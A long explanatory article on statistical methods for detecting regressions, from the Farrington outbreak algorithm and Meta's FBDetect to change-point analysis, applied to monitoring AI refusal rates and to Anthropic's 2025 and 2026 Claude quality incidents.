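Every week the health agency runs an algorithm that compares the number of reports of each of more than 3,300 organisms with the number expected. The statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published the original version in 1996. According to *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016), the algorithm uses only the seven weeks centred on the current calendar week from each of the past five years. It therefore compares a count from early February with counts from 35 past weeks in the same part of winter.

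Thirty-five weeks is a small sample from which to estimate a mean, a trend and a variance. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that the system raised too many false alarms, partly for this reason. Their revision uses all the weeks of the five years and estimates the effect of the season instead of discarding the other seasons. The expected count μ_i in week i follows

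log μ_i = θ + β × t_i + δ_j(i),

where θ sets the general level, β is the trend over time t_i, and δ_j(i) is an adjustment for the part of the year, which the revision divides into ten periods. Because the equation is in logarithms, the adjustments multiply. A δ of 0.69 doubles the expected count.

The original algorithm included a trend only when the data gave clear evidence of one. Noufaily and colleagues always include one, because adding the trend one week and dropping it the next makes the expected count jump for no medical reason.

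If infections occurred independently, weekly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. But one contaminated meal can infect thirty people, so both versions set the variance to φμ_i and estimate φ from the data. Suppose the expected count is 20 reports. With φ = 1, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the limit that counts should exceed by chance 0.5% of the time is about 31.5. With φ = 2, the standard deviation is 6.3 and the limit is about 36.3. A week with 33 reports would trigger an alarm only in the first case. An operator who counts a model's refusals also needs to allow for a variance larger than the mean.

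A large outbreak last February also raises the expected count for this February and may hide a new outbreak. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to past weeks that were unusually high for their season. The original version did this whenever a week's standardised residual (roughly, its distance above the expected count in standard deviations) was greater than 1. In normally distributed data, about 16% of ordinary weeks are that high. Giving them less weight makes the estimated mean and variance too small, which lowers the limit and produces false alarms. According to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (2025), the version that the UK Health Security Agency uses now starts at 2.58, which only about 0.5% of ordinary weeks exceed. It divides the weight by the square of the residual, so a week with a residual of 4 counts for a sixteenth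 as much as an ordinary one.

For each organism the algorithm then computes an exceedance score,

X = (y − μ) / (U − μ),

where y is this week's count, μ the expected count and U the upper limit. A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. With an expected count of 20 and a limit of 36.3, a week with 45 reports scores 1.5. Staff receive the alarms in order of their scores, which matters when there are thousands of organisms. Even with perfect predictions, a 0.5% limit applied to 3,300 common organisms would raise about 16 false alarms a week. Many organisms are too rare for this, and the system ignores any with fewer than five reports in the past four weeks.

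### What the revision gained and lost

To test the revision, Enki and colleagues needed data in which they knew where the outbreaks were. They took about twenty years of real reports and split each organism's history into an ordinary part and an outbreak part. They then moved the outbreaks forward by exactly one year, which kept them in season, and recombined the two parts. They tested two forms of the revision, one that sets the limit with a normal approximation and one that uses a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts with extra variance. The figures below cover 959 organisms.

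| | Original | Revised, normal limit | Revised, negative binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per week | 1.63% | 0.87% | 0.76% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Average delay in outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 weeks | over 2.4 weeks | over 2.4 weeks |

Across 959 organisms, these rates amount to roughly 16 false alarms a week for the original and seven or eight for the revision. The revision's detection rate was a few percentage points lower, and it detected the longest outbreaks a week later. When Noufaily and colleagues (2013) ran both systems on real data, the revision also raised far fewer alarms.

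The table calls for a little caution, because several people worked on both the revision and its test. The test also classified high values as outbreaks using a regression with seasonal factors, which resembles the revised algorithm more than the original. In the ordinary part of the data, it replaced those values with lower ones, which removed many of the chance peaks that would have caused false alarms. The real false-alarm rates are therefore probably higher for all three versions, and none achieved the intended 0.5% even with those peaks removed.

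### Meta's search for wasted computing power

Meta's system, FBDetect, looks for performance regressions, which are changes to code or configuration that make software run slower or use more computing resources. It does not measure the behaviour of AI models, but it is relevant here because it has to find tiny, lasting changes in data that vary by the hour, and because Meta has published its record of false alarms.

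*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitors about 800,000 time series, including processor use, memory, delay and error rates, for hundreds of services on millions of servers. The smallest regression it can detect is 0.005 percentage points of a service's processor time. On one platform, which runs on more than half a million servers, about 80 regressions a year are between 0.005 and 0.01 percentage points, and together they would waste about 4,000 servers.

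A change of 0.005 percentage points is too small to see in the total, so FBDetect measures each function in the code separately. It takes occasional snapshots of what the servers are running, and a function that appears in 8 of 100 snapshots is estimated to use 8% of the processor time. If a function normally uses 0.1%, a rise of 0.005 points increases its usage by 5%. The function's usage also varies much less than the total. For the same reason, monitoring only work requests made the faulty update in the invented AI service easier to see.

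FBDetect looks for the smallest changes by comparing the latest four hours with the ten days before. It uses CUSUM and a fitting procedure to find the point that best splits the data into two periods with different means, then tests whether two means fit significantly better than one. In one month this produced 3.96 million candidate changes on that platform alone. Nearly all of them came from server failures, maintenance, bursts of traffic and other disturbances that ended without a fix.

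Meta needed three attempts to filter these out. The first version looked for an opposite change that cancelled the original one, but it discarded real regressions when the series dipped briefly afterwards. The second checked whether the values were falling back to their past level, but it failed whenever the past data it chose contained a spike. The current version divides the range of values into 20 bands. If most values after the change lie in bands that the series rarely occupied before, FBDetect treats them as a new pattern and usually keeps the candidate. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate only if the rise is large compared with past peaks, lasts, and is still present in the most recent data. For the smallest regressions, the system waits another six hours to check this.

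FBDetect next checks whether seasonal effects explain a candidate change. It splits the series into a repeating cycle, a slow trend and a remainder, removes the cycle and compares the medians before and after the candidate change. If the difference is small relative to the remainder's standard deviation, it discards the candidate. FBDetect looks for sudden changes before removing the cycle because the removal smooths the data and can blur a sharp step. A separate procedure for gradual changes removes the cycle first.

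Measuring each function separately creates a new kind of false alarm. When a programmer moves code from function A to function B, B's resource use rises although the service does no more work. FBDetect therefore checks the total for a larger group, such as all the functions in the same class or all those that one code change touched. If that total hardly moved, it treats the rise as a shift within the group. This is the reverse of a mix shift, because the parts change while the total does not. An AI operator would see the same pattern if an updated request classifier moved difficult requests from "leisure" to "work". The refusal rate for work requests would rise while the overall rate stayed the same.

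One code change can increase the processor time used by hundreds of functions that call the changed one, setting off many alarms with the same cause. FBDetect merges these duplicate alarms in two passes. A fast pass groups alarms of the same type by the shape of their time series, the names of the functions and the code changes that might have caused them. A slower pass compares the remaining alarms in pairs, including alarms about different measures, such as processor time and throughput.

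Finally, it ranks the code changes that programmers deployed just before the rise, partly by how much of the rise each one accounts for. For example, if a function's share goes from 9% to 14%, and 4 of those 5 points come from snapshots that include functions a code change modified, that change accounts for 80% of the rise. The ranking also uses how closely the code change's description matches the regression's, and the correlation with other series, such as one that records which algorithm a service is using.

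The next table follows the 3.96 million candidates through the filters. The counts come from the rounded ratios that Yoon and colleagues report.

| After this step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Detecting changes | 3,960,000 |
| Removing passing disturbances | 10,800 |
| Removing seasonal effects | 8,500 |
| Removing changes below the size limit | 5,100 |
| Merging repeats from overlapping periods | 4,600 |
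| Merging similar alarms | 1,100 |
| Removing moved costs | 650 |
| Merging across measures and periods | 210 |

Programmers received 217 reports that month, including those of gradual changes. They confirmed 49 as real and marked 21 as false. In 15 of those 21, computation had only moved from one part of the code to another, and the filter had missed this. Programmers marked another 123 reports as resolved without saying whether there had been a problem, and did nothing about the other 24. If the 70 reports they judged are typical, about 30% of all reports were false, which is tolerable for a platform with tens of thousands of programmers. FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and the right change was among its top three suggestions for 71 of them.

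Missed regressions are harder to count, because nobody notices a missed change of 0.005 points. Yoon and colleagues searched three years of incident records for all Meta's services and found one regression that FBDetect should have caught. The filter for moved costs had wrongly discarded it, and a large service then failed 0.015% of the time. An AI operator who copied this filter would risk discarding a real change whenever refusals rose in one group and fell in another.

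The comparison of FBDetect with Yahoo's older EGADS system is less informative. At a tolerable rate of false alarms, the best EGADS method missed 84% of the real regressions. But the test included only regressions that FBDetect had already reported, so FBDetect could not have missed any.

*FBDetect*, sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Meta engineering post, reports that by April 2026 the system was finding thousands of regressions a week across the company, and that an AI agent had begun to help fix them.

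### Forecast, subtract, monitor the rest

The health agency and Meta use versions of the same general method. The operator forecasts the next value from past data, subtracts the forecast from what actually happens, and monitors the difference, called the residual:

e_t = y_t − ŷ_t.

Here y_t is the observed value and ŷ_t is the forecast. If the forecast captures the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, the residuals have a stable mean near zero, as a three-sigma chart or CUSUM requires. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of a model for health data and found that it did significantly better than three methods from EARS, an established surveillance system.

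The forecast and the alarm rule are separate choices. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), for instance, combines two classical and two neural forecasting models with four alarm rules.

In the invented AI service, the overall refusal rate is 1.6% on weekdays and 2.2% at weekends. If the operator forecasts each day's rate as the average for the same day of the week over the previous four weeks, an ordinary Saturday has a residual near zero. The faulty update raises Monday's rate to 1.95%, a residual of 0.35 percentage points, or about 8 standard errors at 100,000 requests a day. This method detects the fault nearly as well as the standardised rate does, and it doesn't need a classifier.

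However, this works only while the user mix repeats its past pattern. If Monday were a public holiday and people used the service as they do at weekends, the rate would be 2.2% and the residual 0.6 points, almost twice the residual from the fault, although the standardised rate would not change.

### New services and one-off events

The revised Farrington algorithm fits five years of data. SARS-CoV-2 had no earlier years of data in 2020, so health officials in England had to adapt the algorithm to monitor it. FBDetect uses ten days of history in most of its settings. That is enough to learn a daily cycle, but it covers only one or two weekends and is too short to show the effect of school holidays.

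AI providers may replace a model before it has been in service for a year, so its own logs will never show a full seasonal cycle. Part of the forecast can come from older logs, though, because the season mostly affects the users. An operator could forecast each group's share w_k(t) from previous years and take the refusal rates p_k from the new model's first days:

R̂(t) = Σ_k ŵ_k(t) × p_k.

If the new model refuses 0.8% of work requests and 2% of leisure requests, the usual shares of work and leisure requests give a forecast refusal rate of 1.16% for weekdays and 1.52% for weekends, even before the new model has run on a weekend. The forecast fails if the new model attracts different users, which can easily happen when the company advertises the release.

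A product launch has no comparable past week either. Down-weighting keeps last year's launch from distorting this year's baseline, but it doesn't provide a baseline for the week of a new launch. Meta has the same difficulty. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real regressions for which FBDetect had not identified a cause, and 28 of them had no single clear cause. The most common reason was a new feature that was expected to use more computing power. Planned changes in server capacity also cause false alarms, and Meta intends to check alarms against a list of these changes.

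An AI operator could keep a similar calendar of launches, holidays and tax deadlines. Silencing the alarms on those dates would be unwise, because a launch is also a likely time for a new fault. Checking refusal rates within groups on those dates is safer, at least for groups that existed beforehand.

Meta's most effective filter, which lets FBDetect ignore disturbances that pass, would also need rethinking. It suits wasted processor time, which matters little once it stops. But a model that gives dangerous instructions for an hour may do lasting harm even if it then returns to normal.

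### How a moving baseline absorbs slow harm

To avoid needing a long history, operators often compare each week with the average of the previous four. This baseline adapts to new users and new seasons, but it also adapts to a model that is slowly getting worse, so the comparison can miss a gradual decline.

Suppose the refusal rate has been steady at 1.6% and then rises by 1% of its current value every week, with no change in the users. One monitor compares the rate with its four-week moving average, and another compares it with the original 1.6%.

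| Week | Refusal rate | Average of previous four weeks | Excess over moving average | Excess over original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.600% | 1.600% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 1.616% | 1.600% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.632% | 1.604% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1.665% | 1.624% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 1.682% | 1.640% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 26 | 2.072% | 2.022% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| 52 | 2.684% | 2.619% | 2.5% | 67.8% |

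From the fourth week on, the rate stays 2.5% above the moving average as it climbs. With an alarm threshold of 5%, the limit FBDetect uses for changes in throughput, the fixed baseline raises an alarm in week 5. The moving baseline never does, even though after a year the model refuses two-thirds more requests than it used to.

For slow growth of g per week and a window of m weeks, the excess settles at about g × (m + 1)/2. The excess would reach 5% only with a nine-week window, and a baseline that long would mix seasons that the short window was meant to keep apart.

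A limit set in standard errors works better if there is enough data. At 100,000 independent requests a day, the weekly rate is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the moving average in week 4 and about 3.0 in week 52, so the chance that it passes a limit of three standard errors in any one week rises from about a quarter to about a half. At 10,000 requests a day, the gap grows only from about 0.8 to 1.0 standard errors, and the weekly chance of an alarm rises from about 1% to 2%.

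The Farrington algorithm can include this kind of growth entirely in its baseline. A rise of 1% a week is a straight line on a log scale, so once the algorithm has data from enough rising weeks, the trend term β matches the rise exactly and leaves none of it in the residual. This may suit health officials, who are looking for sudden outbreaks, but a steady rise in refusals may itself be the fault.

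FBDetect has a separate procedure for gradual change, which compares the start of the smoothed trend with its end. But the longest analysis window Yoon and colleagues list is nine days, and the rate in the example would rise by only 1.3% in that time.

An operator can add a second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the first month after a model's release. This comparison works better with standardised rates, because changes in the users would soon set off alarms if it used the overall rate.

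### Simple and complex detectors

Recent comparisons give little support for replacing this adjustment by hand with one of the many neural networks proposed for detecting anomalies in time series. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 checked time series, and tested 40 detectors on it. The best detector on single series was Sub-PCA, a statistical method that learns the common shapes of short stretches of data and looks for stretches that do not fit them. Neural networks did better on data with many series at once, and large pretrained forecasting models did well on isolated odd values.

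Liu and Paparrizos also explain why earlier papers had made neural networks look so good. Many used a score that counts an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the detector marks any one point in it. Random guessing often marks at least one point in a long stretch. Under this score, random numbers ranked 26th in a comparison with 32 real detectors.

Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, went further with a long-established statistical method. They forecast each value as a weighted sum of the values just before it, choose the weights by ordinary least squares, and use the squared residual as the anomaly score. The method had the best average rank in a comparison with 21 other detectors on six collections of single series. A variant for multiple series also came first on TSB-AD's multiple-series data, the category where Liu and Paparrizos had found neural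 networks strongest. The main comparison used three scores, including the flawed one, but the linear method also led on the two stricter scores.

The linear forecast did worse on anomalies that develop over time. On a strict score from 0 to 1, it got 0.48 for unusual shapes, while the neural detector KAN-AD got 0.77. For unusual trends, the linear forecast got 0.25 and KAN-AD got 0.31, and no detector in the comparison scored higher. A forecast based on the last few values follows a slow drift much as a moving average does, so the linear forecast is poor at detecting gradual decline even though it is the best at finding sudden spikes.

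Researchers still disagree about whether neural detectors are better than simple methods. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) shows that some neural detectors improve when researchers change how they cut the series into windows, although the neural detector TimesNet took about a hundred times as long to run as a simple statistical method. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos warn in *TSB-AutoAD* that a detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another, and *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) reports a consensus among surveys of the field that no detector is best for everything. An operator should probably start with a linear forecast and replace it only if something else does better on the service's own logs.

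None of these comparisons tests whether a detector can distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users. The test data come from sources such as servers, spacecraft and water-treatment plants, and the labels mark only which periods are abnormal.

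## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

Real faults often affect only some requests, unlike the faulty update in the invented service, which affected every work request at once. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers to some users while others noticed nothing, and both times the company took weeks to find the causes.

### Three bugs at once

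The first bug began on August 5, 2025, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Anthropic's routing software started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

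By then two more bugs were active. One was a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle. The other was in the code that picks each next token from the most probable candidates. A fast, approximate method of finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that hid this error, because they believed they had fixed the error's cause.

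| Bug | Began | First fix | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong characters | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong candidates for the next token | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only late in the month, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

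The reports also contradicted each other. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong kind of server never rose above 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the bug had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 44 has a 1 − 0.992^44, or 30%, chance of at least one error. The actual errors were concentrated on some users because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had wrongly received one message usually received the follow-ups too.

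Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company ran benchmarks and spot checks on new versions and released them first to a small "canary" group. These evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect it. The token-selection bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on how many requests the server was processing together and even on whether debugging tools were on. Servers usually process larger batches when they are busy, so the error rate of such a bug could follow the daily traffic cycle and be mistaken for an effect of the users.

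Privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when Anthropic's engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Like user ratings, the conversations they could read came mostly from users who chose to give feedback.

### How unaffected answers hide a fault

Anthropic has not published failure rates for the affected answers, so the following ones are invented. Suppose a grader marks 5% of normal answers as failures and 15% of affected ones. If a share s of the traffic is affected, the overall failure rate rises by s × 10 percentage points. For this rise to equal three standard errors, the operator needs

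n = 9 × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.10 × s)² ≈ 43 / s²

graded answers. The share is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of answers. This is dilution: the unaffected answers add noise to the total but carry no information about the fault.

| Share affected | Graded answers needed in the total | Random answers to grade to get 43 from the affected slice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 | 43 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 1,700 | 270 |
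| 0.8% (early August) | 670,000 | 5,400 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 13 million | 24,000 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Vertex AI) | 2.7 trillion | 11 million |

When the share of misrouted requests grew from 0.8% to 16%, the number of graded answers needed to detect the problem fell by a factor of 400. This probably explains much of why the complaints were ambiguous for three weeks before becoming clear by the end of August.

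These numbers are minimums, because a fault whose expected effect is exactly three standard errors exceeds a three-sigma limit only about half the time. A 90% chance of detection requires about 120 answers inside the slice and 1.4 million in the total. Sticky routing raises these numbers further because it correlates the affected answers.

Even 1.4 million graded answers would not solve the problem of changing users. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.08%. Any change in the user mix that moves the rate by 0.1 percentage points would hide the fault or be mistaken for it, and the weekend swing in the invented service's refusal rate was six times as large. The failure rate triples among the affected requests, which few changes in the user mix could cause.

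However, separating the traffic by model and platform was not enough in August, because the 0.8% was already a share of the requests to one model. The operator also needed to separate out short requests on long-prompt servers, which requires logging the type of server that answered each request. It could then compare short requests on the two types of server during the same hour. If the router had chosen between the servers without regard to the user or the task, both groups would have had the same mix of users, and the comparison would have needed no seasonal baseline. The comparison has to be limited to short requests because the long-prompt servers also handle long prompts.

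A better measure can help as much as a better slice. Suppose that one English-language answer in 100,000 normally contains Thai characters, and that the second bug put them into 1% of the answers it affected. With 0.8% of answers affected, a sample of 100,000 would contain about nine such answers instead of one. That difference is easy to detect, and a short script can check for the characters without a grader. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. However, such tests can be written only for faults that somebody has thought of.

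### The price of a thousand slices

Operators seldom know in advance which slice will fail, but monitoring every slice produces many false alarms. With 20 models and versions, 5 platforms and 10 kinds of request, there are already 1,000 slices. Checking each one hourly against three-sigma limits takes 24,000 checks a day. Each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the operator would get about 65 a day even when nothing is wrong.

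The true number of false alarms is higher when slices are small. If each check uses 43 graded answers and the normal failure rate is 5%, the upper limit is just under seven failures. The exact binomial probability of seven or more failures is 0.5%, about four times the one-sided probability under the bell curve, which results in about 120 false alarms a day.

The simplest remedy is a stricter limit. To average one false alarm a week over 168,000 checks, each check can raise a false alarm about six times in a million. Grading 150 answers per slice and raising an alarm at 22 failures achieves this, and a slice in which every answer was affected would average 22.5 failures. Watching a thousand slices instead of one therefore increases the grading from 43 answers per slice to about 150, or 150,000 an hour across all the slices. If the same answers were pooled, a fault affecting 0.8% of them would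 reach three standard errors in under five hours. Slicing saves some time here, but its greater advantage is that a change in the users is much less likely to hide the fault.

A uniform strict limit is wasteful when a fault affects many slices at once. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. It starts from a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of a deviation at least that large if nothing had changed. The operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a tolerated proportion q. It then finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no greater than

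q × i / m,

and raises an alarm for every slice up to that rank. The following invented example has a thousand slices and q = 10%. All the other p-values are too large to matter.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.00045 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 0.00110 | 0.0006 |
| 7 | 0.00190 | 0.0007 |

Rank 5 is the last within its limit, so the procedure flags the first five slices. This includes the third, which misses its own limit, because the slices ranked after it are evidence that something has changed. A three-sigma rule would have flagged all seven, but it also flags about three slices in a thousand by chance every hour.

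The guarantee is weaker for a monitor that runs continuously. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and if the slices are independent, the procedure raises at least one alarm in a proportion q of hours. With q at 10%, that is more than two hours a day. An operator that will accept only one hour with false alarms a week has to set q to about 0.6%. A slice that goes wrong alone then still needs a deviation of about 4.5 standard errors to raise an alarm, but if 50 go wrong together, each needs only about 3.6.

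Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, is one method for handling an endless series of tests. The monitor has a limited allowance of error probability. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. After an AI service has run for months without a fault, the allowance may be nearly gone, so the monitor is least sensitive when a new fault arrives.

Real slices also overlap and share users, so one unusual customer can set off twenty alarms. An operator would have to merge them, as Meta does with its duplicate alarms. Another simple filter is to wait for a second alarm in the following hour. This would reduce the 65 false alarms a day to about one every six days if successive hours were independent, but the reduction would be smaller because the unusual customer is often still there an hour later.

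### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints in the second episode to three changes in the software around the model. The models and the servers that run them were not at fault.

| Change | In effect | Traffic affected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
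| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sessions with the new prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate switch of Claude Code's default from high to medium effort. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Claude Code displayed a notice about the new default, and most users kept it. But many complained that the model had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

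The second was a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete this reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but the software kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude kept working, increasingly without a record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

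The third was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks without finding a regression. It released the prompt on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed a difference that week could easily have blamed the model.

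Because the three changes affected different traffic on different dates, they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. As in 2025, it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem at first. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. After the investigation began, engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

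In this episode, an operator could have worked out which slices of traffic to check from the changes themselves, without monitoring a thousand of them. The code that deleted old reasoning ran only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so those sessions were the obvious ones to check after March 26. The deletions could also be detected without a grader, because each one altered the start of the conversation and so prevented the server from reusing its stored copy. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

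Comparing resumed sessions with other sessions could be misleading. People return after an hour to long and difficult projects more often than to quick questions, so resumed sessions would probably fail more often even without a bug. A gradual rollout avoids this problem if the operator chooses at random which resumed sessions get the new code, because both groups then contain the same kinds of user at the same time. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. Comparing users at high and medium effort would be less reliable than a random rollout, because those who chose high effort probably had harder work.

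### The 3% drop

Anthropic found the effect of the word limits only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

An effect of this size is easy to miss. Suppose it means three percentage points and the model normally passes 70% of the tasks. The operator would need about 4,200 independent attempts with the line and as many without it (9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03²) for the difference to equal three standard errors. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces the number, because some of the variation between tasks cancels.

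The search that found the drop made many comparisons, so it could have found one by chance. Anthropic does not give the number of lines or evaluations, but testing ten lines on twenty evaluations, for example, would make two hundred comparisons, and a 3% drop in one of them might mean little. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. Removing the line had little downside, so reverting it was sensible even on moderate evidence.

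### One team's logs

While Anthropic was still investigating, a group of its customers published their own figures. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* recounts that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on April 2 that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. The full analysis is in Ben Vanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Vanik worked with Laurenzo, and Claude wrote the text from 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

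The main measure, the number of files Claude read per edit, fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.8 in the next three weeks and 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. Users interrupted Claude 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the last. The analysis attributes these changes to shorter reasoning, and its main claim is that the decline matches the dates when Anthropic began to hide the reasoning.

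### Dating a change afterwards

The basic way to find when a change happened in a finished record is to compute the mean before and after every possible split, then pick the split with the largest difference between the two means.

A split near either end has an unfair advantage, because the mean of one or two values varies a lot. The usual correction divides each difference by its standard error. With k of n observations before the split, this amounts to choosing the largest value of

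√(k(n − k)/n) × |mean before − mean after|.

Vanik's weekly ratios, starting with the week of February 2, are 6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6.

| Split before the week of | Mean before | Mean after | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | 6.30 | 2.65 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| February 16 | 5.75 | 2.29 | 3.46 | **4.32** |
| February 23 | 4.77 | 2.20 | 2.57 | 3.63 |
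| March 2 | 4.38 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 3.54 |
| March 9 | 4.00 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| March 16 | 3.70 | 1.77 | 1.93 | 2.73 |
| March 23 | 3.41 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| March 30 | 3.24 | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.54 |

The plain difference puts the change at February 9, based on a single week. The weighted difference puts it at February 16. The record also has an earlier ratio of 21.8, from the last three days of the week of January 26. Including that ratio moves the best split to February 2 if the calculation uses the raw ratios. If it uses their logarithms, which suit ratios better, the best split is still February 16, by a narrow margin.

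The method always finds a best split, even when nothing has changed. To measure how surprising the result is, a permutation test shuffles the weeks and counts how often the best split is at least as good as the one in the original order. In these nine weeks, that happens only when the two highest values fall in the first two places or the last two, or in one ordering in 18. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, and the test assumes that neighbouring weeks are unrelated.

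Repeating the search on the seven weeks from February 16 onwards, to look for a second change, gives a best split at March 9 with a weighted difference of 1.25. March 2 and March 16 score nearly as high, at 1.20 and 1.19. These scores could reflect a sudden fall when Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4, or a steady decline with no event behind it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) correctly concludes that the symptoms in the log analysis closely match the three changes that Anthropic identified as causes, but the largest drop came more than two weeks before the first of those changes.

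### Hidden reasoning

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the headline claim rested on a misunderstanding. He described the setting that hides reasoning as "a UI-only change", which affected the display but not how long the model reasoned. Session files stored on a user's machine no longer contained the reasoning text, so someone analysing them could easily conclude that the model had not reasoned when it had.

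Such an error can be convincing. The proportion of reasoning blocks without text rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58.4% on March 8 and 100% on March 12. If Claude had written 600 characters of reasoning per block throughout, a program that counted missing text as zero would have reported an average of 250 characters on March 8 and zero on March 12. Response times would have seemed to confirm the decline. Claude Code no longer had to wait for summaries of the reasoning, so answers came faster, as they would if the model had started to reason less.

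If Cherny is right about the setting, it was a coincidence that reasoning was hidden around the time quality was poor. The fall in reasoning length has to be judged separately, because Vanik estimated it from the length of each block's encrypted signature, not from the visible text. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, median reasoning length had already fallen by 67% in late February, before any text disappeared. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, while the readable text is only a summary. The estimated number of characters may therefore be wrong, but longer signatures should still mean more reasoning as long as Anthropic did not change their format.

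Cherny did not dispute the fall and named two changes that could have contributed. "Adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, became the default on February 9, and medium effort became the default on March 3 (Anthropic's later report gives March 4). Only the first is early enough to explain a drop in February. The estimate showed no visible drop after the second change. It was about 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. The team may have been using its own effort setting, or the estimate may be too crude to show the difference.

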